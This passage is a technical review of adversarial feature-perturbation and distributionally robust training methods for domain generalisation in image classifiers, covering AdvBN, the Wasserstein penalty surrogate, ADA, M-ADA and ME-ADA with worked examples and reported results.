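Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Preparing for the Worst*, introduced a method that applies the inner loop to feature statistics. They call it Adversarial Batch Normalization, or AdvBN, and published a revised account in 2021 as *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*. For each channel, the adversary controls one multiplier for the mean and one for the deviations from it:

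$$T_\delta(f) = \delta_\sigma\,\big(f-\mu(f)\big) + \delta_\mu\,\mu(f)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_\sigma-1\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\qquad \|\delta_\mu-1\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

If both multipliers are 1, the features do not change. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a value of 5 at one location in an image. With $\delta_\sigma=1.4$ and $\delta_\mu=0.6$, the deviation of 3 becomes 4.2 and the mean becomes 1.2, so the new value is 5.4. At another location, a value of 1 becomes $-1.4+1.2=-0.2$. The contrast between the two locations grows by 40%, while the channel's mean falls.

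The mean $\mu(f)$ is computed over the whole batch, and every image in the batch receives the same multipliers. In the main experiments, the shift acts on 256 channels of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, so the adversary can adjust 512 numbers, two per channel, to raise the loss on a batch of 256 images. A pixel-level adversary could adjust 150,528 numbers for each image of the usual size. AdvBN's adversary is therefore closer to the toy problem's single shift for a whole domain, and it is much less able to exploit the peculiarities of one image. Training shuffles the images between passes through the data, so each image receives different shifts on different passes.

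Because $\delta$ multiplies the existing statistics, the size of a shift is relative to each channel's own scale. A single $\epsilon$ can therefore work for channels whose typical values differ widely, which was difficult with a uniform radius. But a channel with a mean near zero can hardly change its mean. Shu and colleagues also tried adding to the statistics instead of multiplying them, with limits based on the largest mean and the largest deviation of any channel. This did slightly worse on all four of their test sets. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, for example, fell from 76.5% to 75.9%.

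#### Training on clean and shifted features

AdvBN starts from a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet, freezes its early layers, and trains only the layers after the shift. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L\big(g_\theta(T_\delta(f)),y\big) + L\big(g_\theta(f),y\big)\Big]$$

where $g_\theta$ stands for the later layers. The first term is the loss on the shifted features, and the second is the loss on the clean ones. They have equal weight, so the model cannot lower the total by giving up on ordinary images.

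Shifted and unshifted features interfere with each other in the network's batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts each channel's mean over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, and stores running averages of both for later use. Shifted features would distort those averages, so AdvBN gives the later layers an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers that processes only shifted features.

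Batch normalisation can also cancel part of the shift. Changing a channel's mean adds the same constant at every position in every image of the batch. In ResNet-50, only a linear layer lies between the shift and the next batch normalisation layer, so that layer subtracts the constant if it uses the current batch's statistics. It also removes any factor that scales all channels equally. In that case, the adversary can raise the loss only by making some channels vary more strongly relative to others.

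After training, Shu and colleagues choose between two sets of layers for new images. They use the main set when a standard model does nearly as well on the new data as on ImageNet, and the auxiliary set when it does much worse. On Stylized ImageNet, accuracy was 7.4% for the ordinary network, 9.0% for AdvBN with the main layers and 11.9% with the auxiliary layers, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from switching to the auxiliary layers. On ImageNet-Sketch, the corresponding figures were 24.1%, 26.4% and 27.9%. The rule requires labelled images from the target domain, so the results with the main layers are the fairer measure of how AdvBN performs on an unseen domain.

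The search takes fairly little compute. Shu and colleagues compared training times on the same four graphics cards. One training update took 0.17 seconds in ordinary training, 0.83 seconds with AdvBN and 2.95 seconds in pixel-level adversarial training. AdvBN needed only 20 passes through ImageNet, which took an estimated 46 hours, while 90 passes of pixel-level training would have taken 738 hours. Training the original network before applying AdvBN took another 43 hours.

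#### What the shifts look like

In some of the images that Shu and colleagues decoded from shifted features, a dog's fur became smooth or a zebra lost its stripes. Removing the stripes serves the method's purpose by making the model learn to use the animal's shape, but it is risky because stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse.

The researchers altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in this way, using the early layers of a network called VGG-19. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of the shifted images correctly, compared with 45.8% of images that had passed through the same encoder and decoder without a shift. The adversary had attacked only VGG-19 when it searched for these shifts, but they also fooled ResNet-50.

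The recognisable VGG-19 pictures are weak evidence that the shifted features used in training still fit their labels, because they do not come from the layer that AdvBN shifts in the main experiments. When Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with the early layers of ResNet-50, up to that layer, most images had extreme contrast and small textures that were hard to make out. Accuracy fell from 65.7% without the shift to 0.4% with it. They suggest this may be because ResNet features are more sensitive to these perturbations or because the layer is relatively shallow.

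### The bound and the step budget

AdvBN has a formal norm bound, so it is not literally unbounded. In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ is 1.1, which lets each multiplier range from $-0.1$ to 2.1. At 2.1, a channel's variation is more than double its original size. At 0, the variation disappears and the channel has the same value everywhere. A negative multiplier reverses the variation, so the places where a pattern was strongest now have the lowest values. At $-0.1$, though, the reversed variation is only a tenth of its original size.

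The search takes six steps of 0.2, for a step budget of 1.2. The pseudocode does not specify a starting value for the multipliers, but 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the features unchanged. From 1, a multiplier can pass the limits of $-0.1$ and 2.1 only if all six steps go in the same direction, in which case the clip shortens the last step to 0.1. Unless a gradient is exactly zero, each multiplier therefore ends at one of seven values: $-0.1$, 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.1.

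*Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* explains why the two limits are so close. The researchers fixed the step length, increased the number of steps $m$ until they found the best setting, and calculated the bound from $m$ as $\epsilon=0.2m-0.1$.

Pixel-level searches usually have a larger gap between the two. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studies attacks on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and uses 20 steps of a quarter of $\epsilon$ each. Such a search can cross the whole ball and still have steps left to improve its position along the edge.

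| Search | Number of steps × length | Step budget | Bound | Budget divided by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 40 × 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Pixels, CIFAR10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 7 × 2 | 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Pixels, Fashion-MNIST (Durgule) | 20 × 0.25ε | 5ε | ε | 5 |
| AdvBN, ImageNet | 6 × 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| AdvBN, street scenes | 4 × 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

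The street-scene experiment used AdvBN for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The bound matters more here because three steps in the same direction would exceed it. It keeps the multipliers between 0.6 and 1.4, so the adversary can no longer erase or reverse a channel. AdvBN on EfficientNet-B0, a smaller classifier, also has a tighter range, from 0.5 to 1.5. The size of an AdvBN shift therefore depends on the settings.

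### Two versions of the pseudocode

The calculation above assumes that the multipliers always act on the original features. The 2021 pseudocode does this:

$$f_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow \delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu(f)) + \delta_\mu\,\mu(f)$$

In the 2020 version, the corresponding line starts from the features that the previous pass has already shifted:

$$f_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow \delta_\sigma\,(f_{\mathrm{adv}}-\mu(f)) + \delta_\mu\,\mu(f)$$

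The difference looks small, but the multipliers in the 2020 version compound. For example, a channel's deviation multiplier might start at 1 and rise at every step. Each of the six passes applies the current multiplier before updating it, and the program applies the last value once more at the end.

| Pass | Multiplier applied | Spread of the channel, 2021 version | Spread of the channel, 2020 version |
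|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Final | 2.1 | 2.1 | 20.3 |

In the 2021 version, the channel ends with 2.1 times its original spread. In the 2020 version, it ends with about 20 times, because the clip limits each multiplier to 2.1 but doesn't limit their product. If the multiplier falls at every step instead, it reaches exactly 0 on the sixth pass. The 2020 version then loses the channel's variation permanently, since multiplying zero by the final $-0.1$ still gives zero, while the 2021 version keeps the original variation multiplied by $-0.1$.

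These are extreme cases, and a channel whose gradient changes sign would move much less. If every channel grew by the same factor, the next batch normalisation layer could cancel the growth.

The formula in the 2020 paper applies the multipliers to the original features, while the pseudocode compounds them. The compounding may be only an error in the write-up, but it is unclear from the formula and pseudocode which update the experiments used. If they used the compounding update, an $\epsilon$ of 1.1 doesn't describe the size of the shifts.

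### Which layer to shift

AdvBN can act after any layer. Shu and colleagues compared three positions in ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers form five stages. They also trained every network with AutoAugment, a set of ordinary image transformations, and included a control network trained with AutoAugment alone. One of the test sets, ImageNet-Instagram, contains ImageNet photographs with 20 photo filters applied.

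| Position of the shift | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Instagram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 2 | 76.5 | 68.6 | 14.1 | 71.1 |
| After stage 3 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 19.5 | 70.2 |
| After stage 4 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 11.0 | 68.5 |
| No shift | 76.4 | 72.1 | 8.2 | 70.1 |

Stage 4 is the worst position. On corrupted and filtered images, shifting features there gives worse results than leaving AdvBN out. Of the other two, stage 2 is better on corrupted and filtered images, but stage 3 is more than five points better on images repainted in the style of paintings. A researcher who doesn't know the target domain can't tell which position will work better.

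Shu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results at stage 4. Later features are more abstract, so a large change to their statistics may produce chaotic representations that no longer help with classification. The model may also have less capacity to adapt, because only the layers after the shift are trainable. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since moving the shift changes both how abstract the features are and how many layers are trainable. One way to separate them would be to shift the features after stage 4 while training everything from stage 3 onwards.

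The position also affects training time, because the gradient has to pass through every layer after the shift. For the same three positions, from earliest to latest, training took 48, 31 and 15 hours. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition*, likewise report that their feature-perturbation method works best when it perturbs particular modules and layers.

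### Where the search fails

A gradient describes only the slope at the current point, so it gives the search little guidance where the loss is almost flat. For cross-entropy, this happens when the model is confidently right. When the model is confidently wrong, the gradient with respect to its final scores is large, so a high loss does not by itself stop the search. If the adversary instead maximised a loss with an upper limit, such as the probability of a wrong answer, the gradient would also shrink as that probability approached 1.

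Gradients can also disappear inside the network. Many networks use units that turn off, outputting zero and passing back no gradient, when their input is negative. A large shift can turn off many units at once, and the search then can't use gradients through those units to increase the loss further. Signed steps do not solve this problem, because the sign of a zero gradient is also zero.

Even where gradients are informative, the loss is not concave in the shift. It can have several peaks, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one. The usual precaution is to start from several random points and keep the worst result for each example. Durgule does this with three restarts when measuring accuracy under attack. The AdvBN pseudocode runs one search per batch without restarts, so the "max" in its objective is only the best point reached in six steps. Akhtar and colleagues found that repeated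 runs of their unbounded search gave different perturbations, though all contained characteristic features of the target class.

If the gradient steps miss the shift with the highest loss, this is a serious problem in security, since an attacker who searches longer may find it. It matters less for domain generalisation, because natural shifts such as changes in weather are not chosen to fool the classifier, and training on a fairly damaging shift may already help the model. But the worst-case theory for linear models assumes that the adversary finds the true maximum, which is another reason its guarantees do not carry over to deep networks.

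The strength of the search can also vary between models with identical settings. Durgule measured the agreement between successive gradients during a pixel attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for a network trained with a radius of 0.1 and 0.20 for one trained with a radius of 0.2. These measurements come from pixels and one small network, but similar disagreement would matter a great deal in AdvBN, because six steps in one direction move a multiplier to the edge of its range, while six in alternating directions return it to 1. The same number of steps could therefore produce strong shifts at one point in training and weak ones at another.

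The loss at the end of the search may be a poor guide to how a model will cope with shifts larger than those searched. In Durgule's experiment, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses under attacks of size 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440) and similar accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%). Under attacks of size 0.2, however, one classified 8.4% of images correctly and the other 68.2%. Durgule concludes more broadly that average loss does not distinguish strong models from weak ones, but that conclusion compares losses at size 0.1 with accuracies at size 0.2.

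## Replacing the bound with a penalty on distance

AdvBN limits its adversary with a bound and a small number of steps. Another way to limit a shift is to subtract from the loss a penalty that grows with the distance an example has moved. The adversary may then move an example any distance, but moving further helps only while the loss rises faster than the penalty. This approach comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution near the source. Its guarantees depend on a heavy penalty and so cover only small shifts. Domain generalisation needs larger shifts and lighter penalties, for which the evidence is experimental.

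### Distance between distributions

In the worst-case objective of Volpi and colleagues, the adversary chooses a whole distribution $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the source distribution $P_0$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, had already used the same kind of objective against ordinary adversarial attacks. Both papers use a Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other:

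$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x_0)\sim M}\big[c(x,x_0)\big]$$

Here $M$ is a transport plan, which pairs examples from $P_0$ with examples from $P$, and $c(x,x_0)$ is the cost of moving an example from $x_0$ to $x$, often half the squared distance between them.

For example, suppose the source contains two equally likely images and $\rho$ is 1. The adversary could move both images by about 1.41, at a cost of 1 each, or move one image by 2, at a cost of 2, and leave the other alone. The average cost is 1 either way. So $\rho$ limits the average cost over the data set, whereas $\epsilon$ in bounded adversarial training limits how far each image can move.

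Some other distance measures only let the adversary change how often existing examples occur. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with images that the source never produces, which is essential if the target domain is new. Both papers assign an infinite distance to any move that changes the label. This stops the adversary from editing the recorded label, but it doesn't ensure that the shifted image still matches that label.

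### The robust surrogate

For a deep network, nobody can solve the problem exactly for an arbitrary $\rho$. One complication is that all the images share a single budget, so the best shift for one depends on how much the others use. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a fixed price $\gamma$ per unit of cost, a step known as Lagrangian relaxation:

$$\sup_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[L(\theta,x,y)]-\gamma\,W_c(P,P_0)\Big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_0,y)\big]$$

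$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_0,y)=\sup_{x}\Big\{L(\theta,x,y)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\Big\}$$

The robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is the highest value of loss minus penalty that the adversary can reach from $x_0$. Because the penalty has the same weight for every image, each image can be handled separately, and the search over distributions reduces to the familiar search for one shifted example at a time.

The two problems are closely related. For any fixed model,

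$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]\Big\}$$

The penalty weight $\gamma$ that corresponds to a given bound $\rho$ depends on the model, so it changes during training. A researcher who fixes $\gamma$ learns the corresponding $\rho$ only afterwards, by averaging the distances of the shifts that the search found.

### What a large penalty weight guarantees

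Suppose the gradient of the loss never changes by more than $S$ per unit of distance, so the loss has an upward curvature of at most $S$. Half the squared distance has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so subtracting $\gamma$ times it lowers the objective's curvature by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is larger than $S$, the objective is strongly concave, which means it has a single peak that gradient ascent approaches quickly.

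A two-class classifier shows what happens when $\gamma$ is smaller. If $u$ is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^u)$, whose curvature never exceeds 0.25. The adversary starts at $u=-4$, where the model gives the right class a probability of 98.2%, and is penalized by half the squared distance it moves $u$.

With $\gamma=0.5$, the objective (loss minus penalty) has one peak, at a shift of 0.04. With $\gamma=0.1$, it has two peaks, one at a shift of 0.22, where its value is only 0.02, and a higher one at a shift of 9.97, where its value is 1.00. The objective dips between them, so gradient ascent from the original example stops at the nearer peak and doesn't reach the higher one.

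When a search can find the true maximum, Sinha and colleagues can certify the trained model. With high probability over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The certificate limits the average loss on every population within distance $\rho$ of the true source, including populations that nobody has sampled. It does not promise that the model will classify any particular image correctly. Apart from $\varepsilon_n$, the limit is tight when $\rho$ equals the average cost of the shifts found on the training set.

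The inequality holds for every $\gamma$, but its right-hand side contains the true maximum $\phi_\gamma$, which gradient ascent can miss. In the two-class example with $\gamma=0.1$, gradient ascent would find 0.02 instead of 1.00, and a certificate computed from that value would be false. Networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for negative inputs, have a loss that is not smooth, and finding the worst shift for them is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead. They also warn that $\varepsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical use, and leave it out of their plotted certificates.

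On MNIST, they trained a network of smooth units with $\gamma$ set to about 0.37. The objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly and withstood PGD attacks better than networks trained with other adversarial methods. But they say that for small $\gamma$ their method "becomes a heuristic like other methods", and it did worse than the other methods against large attacks. Domain generalisation needs large shifts, so a method for it has to work without the certificate.

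Recent papers extend the theory but still face this trade-off. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) also describes the problem with an arbitrary $\rho$ as intractable, fixes a penalty weight instead, and cites the strong concavity that a large weight provides. It uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which normally makes the penalty proportional to distance rather than to its square. Such a penalty has no curvature along a straight line away from the original example, so the argument about curvature would not apply. An example would stay in place if the loss always rose by less than $\gamma$ per unit of distance, and could keep moving as long as the loss rose faster.

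*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves error bounds for neural networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a set rate. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the gap between the trained network's worst-case error and the best achievable one shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the true function. With $\alpha=1$ and only ten inputs, the exponent is $-1/23$, so halving the bound takes about eight million times as much data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. For images, then, the bound is far too weak to explain why a method works or to help a researcher choose between methods.

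*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies the surrogate to models that change the data they later receive, such as a credit-scoring rule that applicants adapt to. The penalty weight in this setting can depend on the model. The paper analyses the convergence of two training algorithms under standard regularity assumptions, but this analysis does not address whether a photograph classifier can recognise sketches.

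### How the penalty sets the size of each shift

Even without a certificate, a penalty distributes shifts differently from a norm ball. Let $z_0$ be the features of an image and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. If the loss is close to a straight line near $z_0$, the adversary chooses the shift $d$ that maximises

$$g^{\mathsf T}d-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|d\|^2$$

The solution is $d=g/\gamma$, so each image moves a distance proportional to how steep the loss is at that image.

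| Length of the gradient | Shift in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 | Shift with $\gamma=1$ | Shift with $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

With a norm ball, the adversary moves both images to the edge, because any increase in loss helps it and distance inside the ball isn't penalized. With a penalty on distance, it stops when moving further would increase the penalty more than the loss.

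Volpi and colleagues refine this calculation by including the curvature of the loss. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the features, the shifted features are approximately

$$z_0+\big(\gamma I-H\big)^{-1}g$$

This is a regularised Newton step. For example, in a direction where the loss curves upwards by 0.5, a gradient of 0.1 with $\gamma=1$ produces a shift of 0.2 instead of 0.1, because the slope increases along the way. The proof requires $\gamma$ to exceed the maximum curvature and assumes that some image exists for every possible list of feature values. In the two-class example with $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives a shift of 0.22, which matches the nearer peak but does not locate the higher one.

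The penalty also implies a maximum shift. In the last hidden layer, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$g=\sum_j p_j w_j-w_y$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, $w_j$ is the list of weights that the final layer uses to score that class, and $y$ is the correct class. This gradient can never be longer than the largest distance $G$ between $w_y$ and another class's weights. At a peak, the gradient must equal $\gamma d$, so no peak lies further away than $G/\gamma$. If $G$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1, the limit is 2. If $\gamma$ is one millionth, the limit is two million, and the penalty has practically no effect.

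The cross-entropy gradient is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, so training with the penalty mostly shifts images that are difficult for the model. The instance-adaptive training of Balaji and colleagues does the opposite and gives larger radii to images that the model classifies robustly. Some of the difficult images may also be ambiguous to people, and a large shift is most likely to invalidate the label of an already ambiguous image.

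Training on the surrogate also discourages steep losses in general. For a large $\gamma$, the surrogate is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\|g\|^2/(2\gamma)$, so a model can lower it by making its loss less sensitive to the features. (The main text of Volpi and colleagues has $1/\gamma$ in place of $1/(2\gamma)$, but the calculation in their appendix gives the smaller factor.)

### Adding hard examples to the training set

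Volpi and colleagues use the penalty to create new training images. Their algorithm, which later papers call ADA or GUD, works as follows on the digit data sets:

1. Train the model for 100 updates on the current data set.
2. Draw as many images from the data set as it had at the start.
3. Move each image by 15 gradient steps that raise the loss minus the penalty.
4. Add the shifted images to the data set with their original labels.
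5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for $K$ rounds, then continue training on the enlarged data set.

Each step in the search is

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\nabla_x\Big\{L(\theta,x,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z(x)-z(x_0)\|^2\Big\}$$

where $z(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer and $\alpha$ is 1. The steps change pixels, but the penalty depends on features, so a large change of colour may cost little.

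This is plain gradient ascent with raw gradient steps, no projection and no fixed limit on distance. The pseudocode doesn't clip the pixels to their valid range either. In practice the number of steps still limits the distance, because 15 steps along small gradients do not go far. But a later round can start from an image that an earlier round has already shifted, and it then measures the penalty from that new starting point, so several small shifts can add up to a large one.

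Measuring distance in features weakens the link with the theory, so Volpi and colleagues' description of the procedure as heuristic seems fair. The concavity argument requires the penalty to curve upwards in every direction the search can move. They note that this can be proved for linear networks, but their experiments use deep ones. Their formula for the surrogate's gradient also treats the feature distance as fixed, although training changes the layers that define it.

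This algorithm keeps the added images in the data set after the model has changed, whereas AdvBN runs a new search for every batch. Keeping the images saves computation, but one that fooled the network in the first round may be easy for it by the third.

Volpi and colleagues train seven models, with values of $\gamma$ from 1 down to one millionth, to avoid relying on a single choice. For each test image, they use the prediction of the model that assigns the highest probability to its top class. This rule needs no target labels, but it assumes that confidence indicates accuracy, and a network can be confidently wrong in a new domain. The rule is also hard to apply to semantic segmentation, where the model makes a separate prediction for every pixel.

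### Results on digits and street scenes

For the digit experiments, Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images and tested it on four other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| $\gamma=1$, one round | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| $\gamma=1$, four rounds | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |
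| $\gamma=10^{-6}$, four rounds | 32.8 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 78.4 |
| $\gamma=10^4$, four rounds | 34.0 | 57.9 | 44.3 | 78.1 |

Four rounds raise accuracy by three to six points on the three distant collections and lower it slightly on USPS, the collection most like MNIST. As in the toy regression problem, a model trained for a large shift can do worse when the actual shift is small. One round with $\gamma=1$ barely improves accuracy.

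More surprisingly, changing $\gamma$ by a factor of ten billion makes hardly any difference. Most of the differences between the last three rows are smaller than the standard deviation from run to run, which on SVHN is about three points. If the penalty controlled the size of the shifts, and that size mattered much, the rows should differ more. At the smallest value, the penalty is probably negligible and the 15 steps limit the shift. At the largest value, steps of length 1 may be too coarse for such a steep penalty, so the search may overshoot instead of settling near the original image. Volpi and colleagues see the insensitivity as an advantage because nobody can tune $\gamma$ on target data. It also means the experiment offers little evidence that the penalty is what makes the method work.

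The number of rounds has a clearer effect, but the cause is uncertain because additional rounds both move images further from the source and add more images, made at different stages of training.

Volpi and colleagues also compared penalties on feature distance and pixel distance, and the feature penalty gave better results in unseen domains. They used $\gamma=10^4$ for both, although distances in the two spaces aren't comparable. The pixel penalty may have done worse only because it was too strict.

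The ensemble of seven models did better than single models on the distant collections, and better than an ensemble of ordinary networks with different starting weights. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, later measured an average accuracy of 55.8% for the ensemble and 54.6% for a single model, which is a small gain given that the ensemble has seven times as many parameters.

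The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a dataset of computer-generated driving scenes from three locations (a highway, a city like New York and an old European town) in five conditions (dawn, fog, night, spring and winter). Volpi and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 900 images from one location in one condition, then tested it in the other two locations under all five conditions. They used one round with $\gamma=1$ and 50 steps per image. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas for each class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

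For every highway condition, the method raised the average score over the ten test sets, by 3.5 to 8.6 points. The largest gain came from training on night scenes, where the average rose from 13.1 to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model trained on night scenes becomes strongly biased towards dark scenes, and that the adversary's images counteract this. But after training on the city in spring, the method lowered the average from 20.2 to 17.9.

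Qiao and colleagues ran the same method on three of the highway sources, with much better baselines.

| Highway source | Ordinary, Volpi and colleagues | With the penalty method | Ordinary, Qiao and colleagues | With the penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Fog | 15.0 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| Spring | 16.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

The method added 4.7 to 7.3 points on these sources in the original experiments, but 1 to 2 in the rerun. For fog and spring, ordinary training in the rerun scored higher than the penalty method in the original paper. Both papers report the same type of network, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, so these settings do not explain why the baselines differ so much. The size of the original gain is therefore uncertain.

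### M-ADA: pushing examples away from the source

Qiao and colleagues argue that a penalty on feature distance keeps the new images too close to the source. Their method, Meta-Learning based Adversarial Domain Augmentation (M-ADA), adds a reward for looking unfamiliar. The adversary maximises

$$L(\theta,x,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z(x)-z(x_0)\|^2+\lambda\,\|x-V(x)\|^2$$

Here $V$ is a Wasserstein autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it, while keeping the codes close to a chosen distribution. The researchers first train $V$ on the source domain, so it rebuilds source-like images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The last term therefore grows as an image moves away from the source. The middle term still keeps the features near their original values. Together, the two terms favour images that look unlike the source but whose features in the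 classifier stay close to the originals.

After each round, $V$ also trains on the newly shifted images, so they no longer count as unfamiliar in the next round. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) notes that pre-training the autoencoder requires more computation.

M-ADA also trains the classifier with meta-learning. At each iteration, it makes a trial update on source images and measures the resulting model's loss on the shifted ones. The real update then lowers the loss on both. This produces one model instead of an ensemble of seven.

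Qiao and colleagues tested the parts separately on digits and on the most severe level of CIFAR10-C.

| Method | Digits, average accuracy | CIFAR10-C, highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| M-ADA without the autoencoder term | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| M-ADA without the feature penalty | 58.7 | not tested |
| M-ADA without meta-learning | 58.6 | 64.2 |
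| Full M-ADA | 59.5 | 65.6 |

The push away from the source matters most, and removing it lowers accuracy on digits by about four points. Removing the feature penalty lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points, although nothing in the objective then limits how far the image moves. The search takes only a few steps, which seems to be enough to keep most images from becoming useless. This agrees with the insensitivity to $\gamma$ in the earlier digit experiment and suggests that these methods depend on their step count more than their formulas imply.

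The autoencoder term raised the Wasserstein distance between the source and the new images from 0.032 to 0.078. On SYNTHIA, the gains over the earlier penalty method were 2.7 points for dawn and about half a point for fog and spring. Qiao and colleagues describe the SYNTHIA improvements as less significant than those on the other data sets.

### ME-ADA: adding uncertainty to the objective

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, make a simpler change. Their method, ME-ADA, keeps the algorithm of Volpi and colleagues but adds the entropy of the model's prediction to the adversary's objective:

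$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,h(\theta,x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0),\qquad h(\theta,x)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one class all the probability, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The adversary therefore searches for images on which the model is uncertain as well as images that it gets wrong. The extra term takes one line of code and needs no second network.

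Their argument for it comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation discards whatever in the input doesn't help with prediction. Images should be hard for the model when it fails to discard such details, and the entropy of its predictions gives a lower bound on how much of that detail remains. But the derivation is loose, because it treats a prediction as one definite class when proving the bound and as a set of probabilities when computing the entropy.

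In the two-class example, a more practical explanation is that the entropy term moves images the model already classifies with confidence, which the loss alone would barely move. At $u=-4$, the gradient of the loss is 0.018. The gradient of the entropy is 0.071, and it contributes 0.71 when $\beta=10$, the weight that Zhao and colleagues use on digits. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the cost is half the squared distance, adding the entropy term increases the shift from 0.02 to about 2.4, and the probability of the right class falls from 98% to 83%. The entropy term also reverses direction once the model has changed its answer, because entropy falls again on the far side of the boundary. A large $\beta$ therefore tends to collect images near the point where the model is undecided.

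On digits, ME-ADA reached 42.0% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 35.7% for the earlier method. It gained 5.3 points on MNIST-M and 2.6 on SYN, but lost 1.3 on USPS. The three papers' averages over the four datasets show how the baselines differ.

| Results from | Ordinary training | Method of Volpi and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues, $\gamma=1$, four rounds | 50.7 | 53.2 | |
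| Qiao and colleagues | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.5 (M-ADA) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 52.9 | 55.5 | 58.7 (ME-ADA) |

M-ADA has the highest average, but its lead of 0.8 points over ME-ADA is smaller than the difference between the papers' baselines. The original method helps in all three papers, by 2.5 to 5.3 points, and larger or better-placed shifts help further in both later papers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on PACS, training on three domains and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 69.9% with the original method to 72.2% with ME-ADA. Accuracy on sketches, the domain they consider furthest from the others, rose from 60.4% to 63.0%. MetaReg, which also uses each training image's domain label, did slightly better on average, at 72.6%.

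On CIFAR10-C, averaged over four types of network and all levels of severity, accuracy was 71.0% for standard training, 75.1% for the original penalty method and 80.5% for ME-ADA. Mixup, a much simpler method that trains on blends of pairs of images without an adversary, reached 76.5%, better than the original penalty method but clearly worse than ME-ADA.

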